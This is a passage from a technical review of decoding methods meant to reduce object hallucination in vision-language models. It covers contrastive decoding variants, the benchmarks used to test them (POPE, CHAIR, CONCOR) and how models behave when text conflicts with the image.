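For questions about objects that were present, the map pointed to the right object 63.2% of the time, judged by annotated boxes, compared with 27.8% when the researchers averaged all the heads. The method may therefore hide the wrong thing in over a third of these cases.

The final step departs from the usual formula. Let $D$ be half the sum of the absolute differences between the two passes' token probabilities, so that 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap. The new logit is

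$$\tilde z_w = \begin{cases} z_w + 3\,z'_w & \text{if } D < 0.5 \\ 2\,z_w - z'_w & \text{if } D \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

When the passes broadly agree, VEGD adds their scores. It subtracts only when they differ strongly, using the standard rule at $\alpha = 1$. In both cases, a plausibility constraint with $\beta = 0.4$ limits the choice of next word.

This rule reverses both outcomes in the earlier example if "fork" and "knife" are the only possible words. In the first case, $D$ is about 0.16, so VEGD adds the scores and gets 3.5 for "fork" and 6.8 for "knife". This leaves in place the error that the ordinary rule corrected. In the second case, $D$ is about 0.31, and adding the scores gives 6.5 for "fork" and 3.8 for "knife", so "fork" wins. VEGD's own passes would produce different logits, but the arithmetic shows that the method relies heavily on $D$ being large when a false answer comes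 from the prior.

Li and colleagues re-ran VCD, AvisC and ONLY (which intervenes in a single layer) in the same software, sampling at a temperature of 1. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. POPE accuracy is averaged over the benchmark's three versions on COCO, and captions are up to 128 tokens long.

| Method | POPE accuracy | Captions with an absent object | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|
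| Ordinary sampling | 80.6% | 53.0% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 80.2% | 58.8% | 75.9% |
| AvisC | 83.4% | 58.4% | 75.2% |
| ONLY | 84.9% | 54.6% | 74.9% |
| VEGD | 85.9% | 48.4% | 78.6% |

VEGD is the only method here that reduces caption errors, and it also raises recall. VCD scores slightly below sampling on POPE, whereas Leng and colleagues' own results, averaged the same way, show a gain of 3.3 points. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method carefully than their own, so neither figure establishes whether VCD outperforms sampling.

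On five newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-9B, VEGD reduced the share of captions that mention an object missing from the image by an average of 3.6 points and raised recall by 2.3. For captions of up to 128 tokens, that share fell from 31.2% to 26.2% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only from 31.8% to 31.2% on InternVL3-9B. These tests compared VEGD only with ordinary sampling.

That choice of baseline matters because VEGD's additive rule makes sampling less random. If the two passes give identical logits, $z_w + 3z'_w$ is four times the original logit, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25. Two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% would become about 84% and 16% before the plausibility constraint. The standard rule leaves logits unchanged when the passes agree. Some of VEGD's advantage could therefore come from less random sampling, and a comparison with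 greedy decoding would show how much.

### Energy-guided decoding

A further method drops the contrast pass. Liu, Deng and Zach (2025), in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*, start from the fact that a language model processes its input through a stack of layers and normally computes logits only from the last. Software can apply the same final calculation to the output of any layer, which gives one set of logits per layer from a single pass. The method then picks the layer $k$ with the lowest energy,

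$$E_k = -\log \sum_w e^{z_w^{(k)}}$$

and chooses the next token from that layer's logits. Most often it selects the second-to-last layer.

Low energy means large logits, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the layer represents the input reliably. But energy is only indirectly linked to accuracy. Adding 1 to every logit in a layer lowers its energy by 1 without changing any probability, so a layer can have the lowest energy because its logits are larger overall, even if it is no better at separating right words from wrong ones.

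The researchers tested the method on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2, comparing it with greedy decoding, VCD and HALC, which contrasts different crops of the image. They report an average gain of 4.82 points over greedy decoding on POPE. Greedy decoding is a harder baseline to beat than sampling, but the gains depend on how often the model already answers yes.

On adversarial questions about images from the GQA dataset, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes 77% of the time, although the correct share was 50%. Energy-guided decoding lowered this to 58% and raised accuracy from 69.4% to 79.6%. On the popular version of the questions about COCO images, greedy decoding was already close to balanced, with 53% yes answers. Energy-guided decoding lowered this to about 42%, and accuracy fell slightly, from 86.0% to 85.8%. Much of the improvement seems to come from reducing yes answers, which helps only when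 the model gives too many of them.

A model that prefers "no" gains no such advantage in captioning. In 500 LLaVA-1.5 captions, the share containing an object absent from the image fell from 17.8% to 12.2%, but the share of mentioned objects that were absent rose from 5.4% to 9.4%. InstructBLIP's rates moved in the same directions. Both changes can occur if the captions mention far fewer objects or if the errors cluster in fewer captions. The reported caption scores do not include recall or length, which would distinguish these explanations. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may suit open-ended text less well because training directly corrects only the last layer's output.

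## Whether contrastive decoding corrects visual errors

Contrastive decoding corrects an error only if weakening the image lowers the score of the object in the image more than the score of the absent object. The accuracy gains reported for VCD and similar methods do not show that this happens, because a method can also gain on a yes/no test by making the model answer yes more often, and on almost any test by making sampling less random. Two research groups have built controls that reproduce these side effects without a contrast pass. A third group measured the change in scores directly and viewed some methods more favourably.

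### A push towards "yes"

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang first tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on the contrast pass alone. Under greedy decoding with the original images, the model said yes to 39.2% of POPE's random questions about COCO images, where yes is correct for half. It said yes to 28.2% with VCD's noisy image and 23.6% with the visual tokens that SID keeps, so damaging the image mostly made the model miss objects rather than imagine them.

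Subtracting a contrast pass that leans towards "no" pushes the final answer towards "yes". Suppose "no" leads "yes" by 0.5 logits in the normal pass and by 2.5 in the contrast pass. At $\alpha = 1$, "yes" gains the difference of 2.0 and wins by 1.5, whether or not the object is in the picture.

Whether VCD improves accuracy depends on how often the model already answered "yes". On the random COCO questions, VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, closer to the correct 50%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about GQA images, the model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. On questions about A-OKVQA and GQA images, where the model's answers were closer to balanced or leaned towards "yes", VCD scored below greedy decoding in all twelve comparisons on LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B.

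Yin and colleagues tested whether VCD's gains could come solely from answering "yes" more often. They built two methods designed only to increase the share of yes answers. The first asks the model in the prompt to answer yes if possible. The second changes "no" to "yes" whenever the two answers' probabilities differ by less than a threshold $\tau$. The table shows accuracy on COCO images, with the share of yes answers in brackets.

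| LLaVA-1.5-7B, greedy decoding | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 87.1% (39.2%) | 85.8% (40.4%) | 83.6% (42.6%) |
| VCD | 88.6% (46.4%) | 86.2% (48.8%) | 81.9% (53.1%) |
| SID | 87.9% (42.4%) | 85.1% (45.1%) | 82.3% (47.9%) |
| Request to answer yes | 87.6% (40.2%) | 86.2% (41.6%) | 83.7% (44.0%) |
| Near-ties become "yes" | 89.6% (44.2%) | 87.3% (46.5%) | 83.6% (50.1%) |

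The near-tie rule beat VCD on all three COCO versions with LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it also added fewer yes answers than VCD, probably because it changes only answers about which the model was nearly undecided. Like VCD, it lowers accuracy where the model already answers yes too often. On the popular GQA questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 79.8% with the near-tie rule and to 82.5% with VCD.

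These controls show that a higher POPE score is not evidence that a model uses the image better. They do not prove that VCD raises scores in the same way as the near-tie rule, since two methods can reach similar scores by changing different answers. Determining whether it does requires looking at how VCD treats individual questions.

### What the plausibility constraint does by itself

Most papers on contrastive decoding compare it with sampling, which introduces a second side effect. The plausibility constraint removes unlikely tokens before the model samples, so it prevents some random errors whatever the contrast pass contains. In one example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would produce the wrong answer about one time in eleven. With $\beta = 0.1$, the constraint removes "yes" because its probability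 is just below a tenth of the top probability, and the model always answers this question correctly.

The researchers therefore ran sampling with the constraint but without contrast. The three contrastive methods also use sampling and the constraint. The table averages the researchers' accuracy results over POPE's three versions.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO | A-OKVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 82.1% | 79.9% | 78.7% |
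| Sampling with the constraint | 83.8% | 81.6% | 80.1% |
| ICD | 83.8% | 81.6% | 79.7% |
| SID | 83.7% | 82.2% | 79.9% |
| VCD | 84.9% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Greedy decoding | 85.5% | 84.2% | 84.8% |

The constraint accounts for about 1.7 of VCD's 2.8-point gain on COCO. The rest comes from the random and popular versions, where extra yes answers help. On A-OKVQA, adding VCD's contrast to the constraint lowers accuracy. ICD's figures on COCO and A-OKVQA, including the share of yes answers, are identical to those of the constraint alone. Either ICD's contrast changed almost nothing or one set of figures was copied from the other.

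Greedy decoding has the highest score in the table. The constraint raises the score only part of the way to that level because, at $\beta = 0.1$, sampling can still pick the less likely answer whenever its probability is above about 9%. Getting the best score on a yes/no test therefore doesn't require the second pass, only taking the most probable answer.

### Following the decision through the layers

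*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines whether contrastive decoding affects false "yes" answers differently from correct ones. The experiment used LLaVA-1.5-7B and 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. Under greedy decoding, the model answered "yes" to 3,453 of the 4,500 questions about present objects and to about 260 of the 4,500 about absent ones.

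Their main tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final calculation to the output of each layer, as energy-guided decoding does. At every layer, they subtracted the logit of "no" from the logit of "yes", once in the normal pass and once in the contrast pass. The difference between the two results is how far contrastive decoding shifts the model towards "yes". A method that corrects hallucinations should shift false "yes" answers towards "no" and leave correct ones unchanged.

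The model contains the information needed for this. A simple classifier trained on the layers' outputs could detect by layer 8 whether the object was in the image, and predict by layer 12 whether the model would give a false yes answer. VCD's push was close to zero up to layer 12, peaked at layer 19 and then shrank, ending at 3.32 logits on false yes answers. A late push could still draw on this information, as the researchers acknowledge, so the results at the last layer matter most.

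| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average push on correct yes answers | Average push on false yes answers | False answers pushed further towards "yes" | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +3.60 | +3.32 | 96.5% | 0.523 |
| ICD | −0.06 | −0.17 | 25.7% | 0.639 |
| SID | +3.11 | +1.61 | 79.7% | 0.691 |

Selectivity is the probability that the method pushes a randomly chosen false "yes" answer further towards "no" than a randomly chosen correct one, so chance is 0.5. VCD's 95% interval is 0.49 to 0.55, which includes chance, and it makes nearly all the false answers more confident. ICD moves false answers towards "no", but only by 0.17 logits on average, while "yes" typically leads by 3.16.

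A weak result could also mean that the test is insensitive. To check this, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial push from the classifier's estimate of whether the object was present, and its selectivity on the same test was about 0.89. They also mixed a small selective component into each method's push. The test detected components 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' average pushes, so it would have detected a strong correction by VCD.

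SID is less clear-cut than their summary suggests. It pushes both correct and false answers towards "yes", but it pushes the correct ones 1.5 logits further. That difference carries some information about the image, even though a yes/no question is a poor way to use it.

### Replacing the contrast with a constant or with noise

If the size of the push on each question carries useful information, replacing it with one constant for all questions should lower accuracy. Bendre and colleagues tried two constants, the method's average push over the 9,000 questions and whichever constant gave the highest accuracy.

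| POPE accuracy, LLaVA-1.5-7B | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 85.49% | 85.47% | 85.47% |
| With the real contrast | 85.04% | 85.04% | 85.89% |
| With the method's average push | 86.48% | 84.93% | 86.43% |
| With the best constant | 86.86% | 86.89% | 86.89% |

The best constant, 0.84 logits in favour of "yes" in the VCD run, beat all three contrastive methods while using no information about individual images beyond the normal pass. The researchers chose it on the same questions they used for testing, which slightly inflates its accuracy, though a single number is unlikely to overfit 9,000 questions much. The average push, which they did not choose for accuracy, still beat the real contrast for VCD and SID.

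This control is nearly the same as the near-tie rule of Yin and colleagues. If "yes" and "no" share all the probability, adding 0.84 logits to "yes" changes a "no" answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities differ by less than about 0.40. The near-tie rule averaged 86.8% on COCO, so two groups got almost the same gain from shifting the threshold for answering "yes".

The comparison with a constant rules out that VCD's question-by-question differences improved its POPE score, but it is less decisive for SID. A fairer test, which Bendre and colleagues did not run, would subtract a constant from SID's actual push. This would remove the general lean towards "yes" while keeping the 1.5-logit difference between correct and false answers. If the result beat the best constant alone, SID's contrast would be contributing to the score.

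When captioning, the model chooses among thousands of words, so a constant cannot replace the contrast, and the researchers used random noise instead. They recorded how much VCD and SID changed the scores of likely tokens, then adjusted the scores by random numbers with a similar average and spread. They kept the plausibility constraint. In 500 COCO captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, 57.2% mentioned an absent object with VCD, compared with 51.4% with its random replacement. For SID, the figures were 51.8% and 51.5%.

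Random numbers therefore did at least as well as the real contrast. But they should not improve captions either. The 51.4% is two points below the 53.4% that the constraint achieved with no adjustment, though two points is only ten captions out of 500, so differences of this size may be chance. SID matched noise, which shows that its caption score does not require information from the image. VCD's larger gap suggests that its contrast does harm. There is no noise test for ICD.

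### Greedy decoding as the baseline for captions

The comparison with greedy decoding is simpler and covers three models. The table gives the share of captions that mention an object absent from the image, then the share of mentioned objects that are absent.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% / 17.3% | 31.2% / 10.4% | 33.5% / 9.1% |
| VCD | 57.2% / 17.4% | 28.8% / 8.9% | 33.5% / 9.5% |
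| SID | 51.8% / 15.0% | 29.6% / 9.9% | 33.2% / 9.3% |
| Sampling with the constraint | 53.4% / 16.3% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 29.7% / 8.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% / 13.9% | 22.8% / 7.3% | 29.4% / 8.1% |

Greedy decoding has the lowest error rates on every model. The constraint alone has lower error rates than VCD on every model and lower than SID on the two newer models. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2, which moves sampling closer to greedy decoding, lowered VCD's caption error on Qwen2.5-VL from 28.8% to 25.1%. Bendre and colleagues also attribute ICD's gains to greedy decoding, but their caption table has no results for ICD.

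The table does not show whether greedy captions have fewer errors because they mention fewer objects. It also compares greedy decoding with contrastive methods that sample, so it does not show how a contrastive method would do if it always chose its own top-scoring token. Yin and colleagues tested this, but did not say which of their models they used. When all the methods decoded greedily, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 21.6% without contrastive decoding to 25.4% with VCD and 24.9% with SID. Sampling is therefore not the only reason contrastive decoding does worse on captions.

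Bendre and colleagues also measured how the methods changed the scores of individual words in the captions. When LLaVA-1.5-7B named an object that was not in the image, VCD had raised the word's score in 66.5% of cases and SID in 51.1%. These figures are biased against the methods, because a word whose score was lowered enough would never appear in the caption. A second count avoids this bias by including every object among the ten highest-scoring tokens at each step. In that count, SID raised the scores of 58.7% of words for present objects and lowered the scores of 61.2% of those for absent ones. VCD raised scores about as often as it lowered them in both groups.

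The paper describes SID on LLaVA-1.5-7B as the only one of nine model-method pairs that clearly shows the intended pattern, in which the contrast raises the logits of words for present objects and lowers those of words for absent ones. This test is stricter than necessary, since only the difference between the two adjustments matters. Judged by that difference, SID favoured present objects on average on all three models, by 0.34 to 0.70 logits, while the averages for VCD and ICD were all within 0.08 of zero.

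### Five options instead of yes or no

*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around this relative difference. It has 2,000 COCO images, each with a question that asks which one of five objects is visible. The four wrong options are an object that often appears with something in the image, one that fits the scene as a whole, one that doesn't fit the scene and one chosen at random. For a photograph with a backpack, the wrong options were a person, a dining table, a zebra and a sink.

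The model answers with a letter, so it has no "yes" to favour and earlier words cannot influence its choice. Each question appears in five orders, with every object taking every position once. The model gets an image right if it answers correctly in at least three of the five.

Their measure, the contrastive grounding margin, is how much more the present object's logit falls in the contrast pass than an absent object's does, averaged over the wrong options and the five orders. A positive margin favours the present object. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, including how many answers each method corrected and how many it changed from right to wrong at $\alpha = 1$.

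| Method | Average margin | Images with a positive margin | Corrected / spoiled | Accuracy, $\alpha = 1$ | Accuracy, $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | – | – | – | 71.1% | – |
| VCD | −0.029 | 41.6% | 62 / 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.393 | 93.6% | 135 / 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.279 | 74.7% | 288 / 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.254 | 98.3% | 255 / 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

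A larger $\alpha$ strengthens the margin's effect without changing its direction. ICD's margins are small and nearly always positive, so raising $\alpha$ mostly corrects more answers. The same applies to AvisC.

A stronger contrast can also make correct answers wrong. If the present object leads by 3.0 and the margin is −2.0, it still leads by 1.0 at $\alpha = 1$ but trails by 3.0 at $\alpha = 3$. SID's margin is negative or zero on about a quarter of the images, and some of these margins are strongly negative. On the 81 correct answers that SID made wrong, the present object fell by an average of 2.28 logits relative to the wrong option that replaced it. VCD's margin is negative more often than positive, so a stronger contrast makes VCD worse.

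The methods ranked in the same order by average margin when Chen and colleagues changed how they chose the wrong options or used images from two other datasets. The ranking did not fully hold on other models. On the 7-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, ICD lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 41.7%, while AvisC raised it to 71.3%. On the 13-billion-parameter version, ICD lowered accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%. InstructBLIP was one of the two models used in the original tests of ICD.

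### CONCOR has no greedy baseline

All the accuracies in the table come from sampling at a temperature of 1. Chen and colleagues do not report results for greedy decoding, which is a serious gap because a contrast pass can improve sampling without adding any information.

Suppose a contrast pass gives all five options the same score. The contrastive formula then multiplies the differences between the original logits by $1 + \alpha$, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.5 at $\alpha = 1$ and to 0.25 at $\alpha = 3$. If the right option has a probability of 60% and each wrong one has 10%, sampling gets at least three of five orders right about 68% of the time. At $\alpha = 1$, the right option's probability rises to 90%, and sampling gets at least three right 99% of the time. Greedy decoding would be right every time in both cases, because the ranking of the options doesn't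 change.

The margin can't reveal this either. When the contrast pass scores the options equally, the margin is the present object's original lead, so it is positive whenever the model already preferred the right answer. A method can therefore have a large, reliably positive margin and correct no errors under greedy decoding. This could explain part of AvisC's result, since AvisC blanks out most of the visual tokens in its contrast pass and improves further at $\alpha = 3$. It fits SID less well, because SID's accuracy falls as $\alpha$ increases, which sharpening alone would not cause.

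Chen and colleagues also ran POPE, so their results can be roughly compared with those for greedy decoding in the other study. They argue that AvisC shows real improvement on POPE because it made the model say yes more often for objects that were present and less often for objects that were absent. The greedy figures below come from counts by Bendre and colleagues, who tested the same model on the same three versions of POPE.

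| POPE on COCO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Yes to present objects | Yes to absent objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |
| Greedy decoding (Bendre and colleagues) | 76.7% | 5.7% | 85.5% |

Greedy decoding beats AvisC on both measures. The two groups' software and prompts may differ slightly, but *The Mirage of Performance Gains* supports the figure with an average of 85.5% for greedy decoding. On POPE, at least, removing the randomness would produce the same kind of improvement as AvisC. Nobody has shown whether this is also true of AvisC's 12-point gain on the five-option questions.

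### Why the two 2026 studies disagree

Both studies find that VCD doesn't work on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They seem to disagree about ICD and SID, which Bendre and colleagues reject and Chen and colleagues find helpful. A difference in model or $\alpha$ can't explain this, since the main tests in both studies use LLaVA-1.5-7B and an $\alpha$ of 1.

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies using different measures. Bendre and colleagues mostly test whether the contrast pushes absent objects down, while CONCOR tests whether it favours present objects over absent ones. The table applies CONCOR's standard to both studies by subtracting the average push on absent objects from the average push on present ones.

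| Extra push for present objects, in logits | Yes answers on POPE | Likely words in captions | CONCOR's five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.28 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| ICD | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| SID | 1.50 | 0.70 | 1.28 |

In each study, SID favours present objects on this measure and VCD has little effect. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because the POPE column covers only questions that the model answered "yes" and the caption column averages over words that did not always compete with each other. Still, SID leads clearly in all three columns.

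How much SID's advantage helps depends on the task. Suppose SID adds 3 logits to a present object and 1.5 to an absent one. In a five-option question, the present object gains 1.5 logits relative to the absent one. In two separate yes/no questions, both answers move towards "yes", and the answer for the absent object may change from "no" to "yes". SID can therefore look helpful in CONCOR and still turn some correct "no" answers into false "yes" answers on POPE.

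The sampling baseline accounts for at least some of the remaining difference. ICD's adjustment is too small to change most greedy answers, but when it favors the right letter, it makes the model more likely to sample that letter. ICD's margin is still larger in CONCOR than in the other two columns, and neither study explains why. One possibility is that an instruction to be a confused object detector spreads the model's probability more evenly across the answer letters, which would produce the sharpening described above. Running CONCOR with greedy decoding would show how much of ICD's gain remains.

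Comparisons with greedy decoding on other tasks suggest that contrastive decoding can sometimes help. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding throughout *Lost in Contrast* and asked models to name the main dish in 2,424 photographs from Food-101, a dataset with 101 kinds of food. VCD beat the ordinary prompt on four of the five models with detailed results. The gains ranged from 0.6 points on MiniCPM-V2.6 to 4.4 points on the Mistral version of LLaVA, which rose from 33.9% to 38.2%. The fifth model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell by 2.1 points.

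The gains did not carry over to VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind users. Answer scores were 1.7 to 4.0 points lower with VCD on all five models. The models also declined to answer less often when the question could not be answered from the photograph. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 12.7% of these questions with VCD, down from 23.5% without it. Noise may help a model distinguish similar dishes while also making it too ready to answer, but the study does not test that explanation.

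### Why yes/no tests and captions disagree

VCD's reputation rests largely on yes/no tests. When Mañas and colleagues reran its original code for *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, they found that it made LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions slightly worse than greedy decoding did:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Greedy decoding | VCD |
|---|---|---|
| COCO: absent objects among those mentioned | 15.05% | 15.76% |
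| COCO: captions with an absent object | 48.94% | 54.18% |
| COCO: object recall | 81.30% | 81.66% |
| COCO: average length | 90.1 | 102.9 |
| AMBER: captions with an error | 31.8% | 42.8% |
| AMBER: coverage | 49.3% | 51.6% |

If the code sampled tokens, as in VCD's main experiments, sampling may account for part of the difference. The comparison by Yin and colleagues, which used greedy decoding, suggests that sampling isn't the whole explanation. Mañas and colleagues conclude that yes/no and caption benchmarks may be less closely related than researchers had assumed.

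One reason is that a model can score higher on yes/no tests by asserting more. LLaVA-1.5-7B answers yes too rarely on POPE's questions about COCO images, so extra yes answers bring their share closer to the correct one. This correction doesn't apply to captions. In the COCO results above, VCD's captions were 14% longer than the greedy ones and 5.2 points more likely to contain an absent object, while recall rose by only 0.4 points.

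The two kinds of test also cover different objects. POPE requires the model to answer questions about objects it might never have mentioned, so a method scores higher if it recognises a chair that the caption would have left out. CHAIR counts errors only among the objects that the model named, which are usually the ones it rated as likely.

Contrastive decoding also has more chances to do damage in a caption than in a yes/no answer, which depends on one word. It changes the scores at every step of the caption, including steps that choose adjectives or connecting phrases. Chen and colleagues found that VCD, ICD, SID and AvisC all made LLaVA-1.5-7B use more descriptive words per 100 words than ordinary sampling did.

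To test whether such words matter, they took 120 captions whose first sentence mentioned no object missing from the image, and added one of two passages before letting the model continue. One passage was neutral, and the other was full of descriptive words, such as "bright" and "colorful", but named no new objects. They then cut each pair of continuations to the same length. After the descriptive passage, 31.7% of the continuations mentioned an absent object, compared with 20.0% after the neutral one.

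The descriptive passage made the model name more objects (195 instead of 135), but the share that were absent from the image barely changed (24.1% instead of 23.7%). The passage also made specific claims about colours that may not have fitted the image, so it was a stronger influence than most captions would be.

This helps explain why AvisC, the best method on CONCOR's five-option questions, produced the worst captions in the same study. On AMBER, 48.0% of its captions mentioned an object that was not in the image, compared with 46.4% for ordinary sampling and VCD, 40.2% for ICD and 39.0% for SID. When the model continued the opening of an AvisC caption by ordinary sampling, the hallucination rate in the continuation rose from 21.3% to 23.3%. Openings from the other three methods raised it to about 22.5%.

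## When guidance from text contradicts the image

Guidance can also amplify the influence of text, such as an instruction, a retrieved document or a list of objects from another program. If that text is wrong about the image, stronger guidance makes a wrong answer more likely.

### The strength at which the answer flips

Suppose a photograph shows a red car and a note describes the car as blue. From the image alone, the model favours "red" over "blue" by 1.2 logits. Guidance based on the note favours "blue" by 0.8 logits for each unit of guidance strength $\lambda$, so the lead of "red" is

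$$1.2 - 0.8\lambda$$

At a strength of 1, "red" still leads by 0.4. The two words tie at 1.5, and at 2 "blue" leads by 0.4. If the image favours its answer by $m$ logits and the guidance pushes the other way by $g$ logits per unit, the answer flips at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{m}{g}$$

Greedy decoding switches abruptly at this point, but sampling probabilities change gradually, so sampling can produce errors well below the threshold. If "red" and "blue" are the only possible words, the chance of sampling "blue" is 23% without guidance, 40% at a guidance strength of 1 and 60% at 2.

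A fixed strength fails most easily where the visual evidence is weak. The guidance pushes equally hard in each row below, but the image's lead differs:

| Photograph | Lead of "red" from the image | Strength at which "blue" takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Dim | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Blurred | 0.4 | 0.5 |

At a strength of 1, the false note changes only the answer for the blurred photograph. But the model is also most likely to misread the colour in a blurred photograph, which is where a correct note would help most. Lowering the strength reduces the influence of true notes as much as that of false ones.

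### Amplifying text by subtracting a pass without it

The usual way to strengthen text is classifier-free guidance, which comes from image generators. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applies it to language models. The model runs once with the guiding text, giving logits $z^{c}_w$, and once without it, giving $z^{0}_w$. The new logit is

$$\tilde z_w = z^{0}_w + \gamma\,(z^{c}_w - z^{0}_w)$$

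At $\gamma = 0$ the text has no effect. At $\gamma = 1$ the model treats the text as an ordinary part of the prompt, and above 1 the formula amplifies the text's effect. Contrastive decoding amplifies the image's effect in the same way when the second pass omits the image, with $\alpha = \gamma - 1$.

This formula also distinguishes errors caused by guidance from errors caused by the conflicting input alone. If adding the note to the prompt moves the scores 0.8 logits towards "blue", the model still answers "red" at $\gamma = 1$, so if it answers wrongly at $\gamma = 2$, guidance caused the error. If the note moves the scores by 1.5 logits, the model already answers "blue" at $\gamma = 1$, without any extra guidance. Guidance adds errors only where the flip threshold lies between 1 and $\gamma$. Experiments that only place false text beside an image measure what happens at $\gamma = 1$, so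 they make it likely that stronger guidance causes errors, but they don't test this.

The plausibility constraint offers little protection when the guidance text contradicts the image. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds such a constraint to classifier-free guidance in text-only models and bases it on the pass with the prompt. A false note makes its own word more probable in that pass, so the word is more likely to meet the constraint.

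*Prompt Highlighter* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2023) brought the technique to vision-language models. A user marks part of the text or the image, and the second pass shrinks the numbers that represent the marked tokens to 1% of their size. The method uses a $\gamma$ of 1.3 and also increases the model's attention to the marked tokens.

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, accuracy on POPE rose from 85.9% to 87.8%, and the score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, rose from 67.0 to 69.5. The researchers obtained these gains by highlighting the whole image, so the results don't show what happens when a user highlights text that contradicts it. Their user study included highlighted text, and people preferred the guided output in 77.3% of 255 valid responses, but the study did not separately measure whether the output was accurate to the image.

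Too much emphasis hurt performance even when the image was highlighted. On the perception part of MME, the model scored 1,528.7 without the method, 1,552.5 at $\gamma = 1.3$ and 1,524.0 at $\gamma = 2$. Most of the gain depended on the change to attention, since guidance on the token scores alone reached only 1,531.1.

### False text already in the prompt

There is much more evidence about conflict between text and image in the input. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) distinguishes several types, including text that assumes an absent object, such as a question about a cat when the photograph shows only a dog, and text that gives the wrong relation between objects that are present.

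*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on questions about images, with correct, false or irrelevant text alongside. GPT-4o wrote the correct and false descriptions, and the prompt included a warning that the text might contain errors. The table shows results for false descriptions on 1,000 questions from VQAv2, a dataset of everyday photographs. Text preference is the share of answers that matched the model's text-only answer, out of those that matched either its text-only or its image-only answer. It is calculated only on questions where those two answers differed.

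| Model | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with false text | Text preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3% | 49.3% | 59.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

Text preference leaves out answers that match neither the image nor the text, so Qwen2-VL-7B could lose 35 points of accuracy with a text preference of only 29.2%. The larger commercial models, which date from 2024, resisted false text best. Their cheaper versions resisted it less, with text preferences of 52.4% for GPT-4o mini and 82.7% for Claude Haiku.

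The result also depends on the task. When models had to identify the brand behind a web page whose HTML code contained misleading names, Molmo's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, but Qwen2-VL-7B's fell only from 89.7% to 86.5%. Phishing sites can use this kind of false text to evade detection.

Telling the model which source to use made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference was 16.8% when it was told to focus on the text and 14.2% when it was told to focus on the image. Putting the text before the image increased text preference in Phi3.5, another open model. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) warns that if a study always uses the same order, its measure of text reliance may partly reflect position.

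The effect of weak visual evidence is clearest in an experiment with blurred images by Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*. They used MC², a benchmark from *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) that pairs each image with text supporting a different answer. The results are for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Image | Correct from the image alone | Image answer, false text present | Text answer, false text present |
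|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| Slight blur | 84.1% | 40.0% | 49.3% |
| Medium blur | 77.4% | 14.1% | 74.0% |
| Strong blur | 65.1% | 3.2% | 84.7% |

With the strongest blur, the model could still answer nearly two thirds of the questions from the image, but it almost never did so when false text was present. The flip threshold predicts this, because blurring reduces the image's lead while the text stays the same.

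A false assumption in the user's request can have the same effect. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies three open seven-billion-parameter models. The researchers kept only images whose objects a model had counted correctly, then asked it to describe a larger number of them, such as four waterlilies "in the image" when there were three. The models followed the false number roughly 20% to 40% of the time with two to four objects, and the rate approached 80% to 90% with more than four. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models were also less confident in their original counts when there were more objects.

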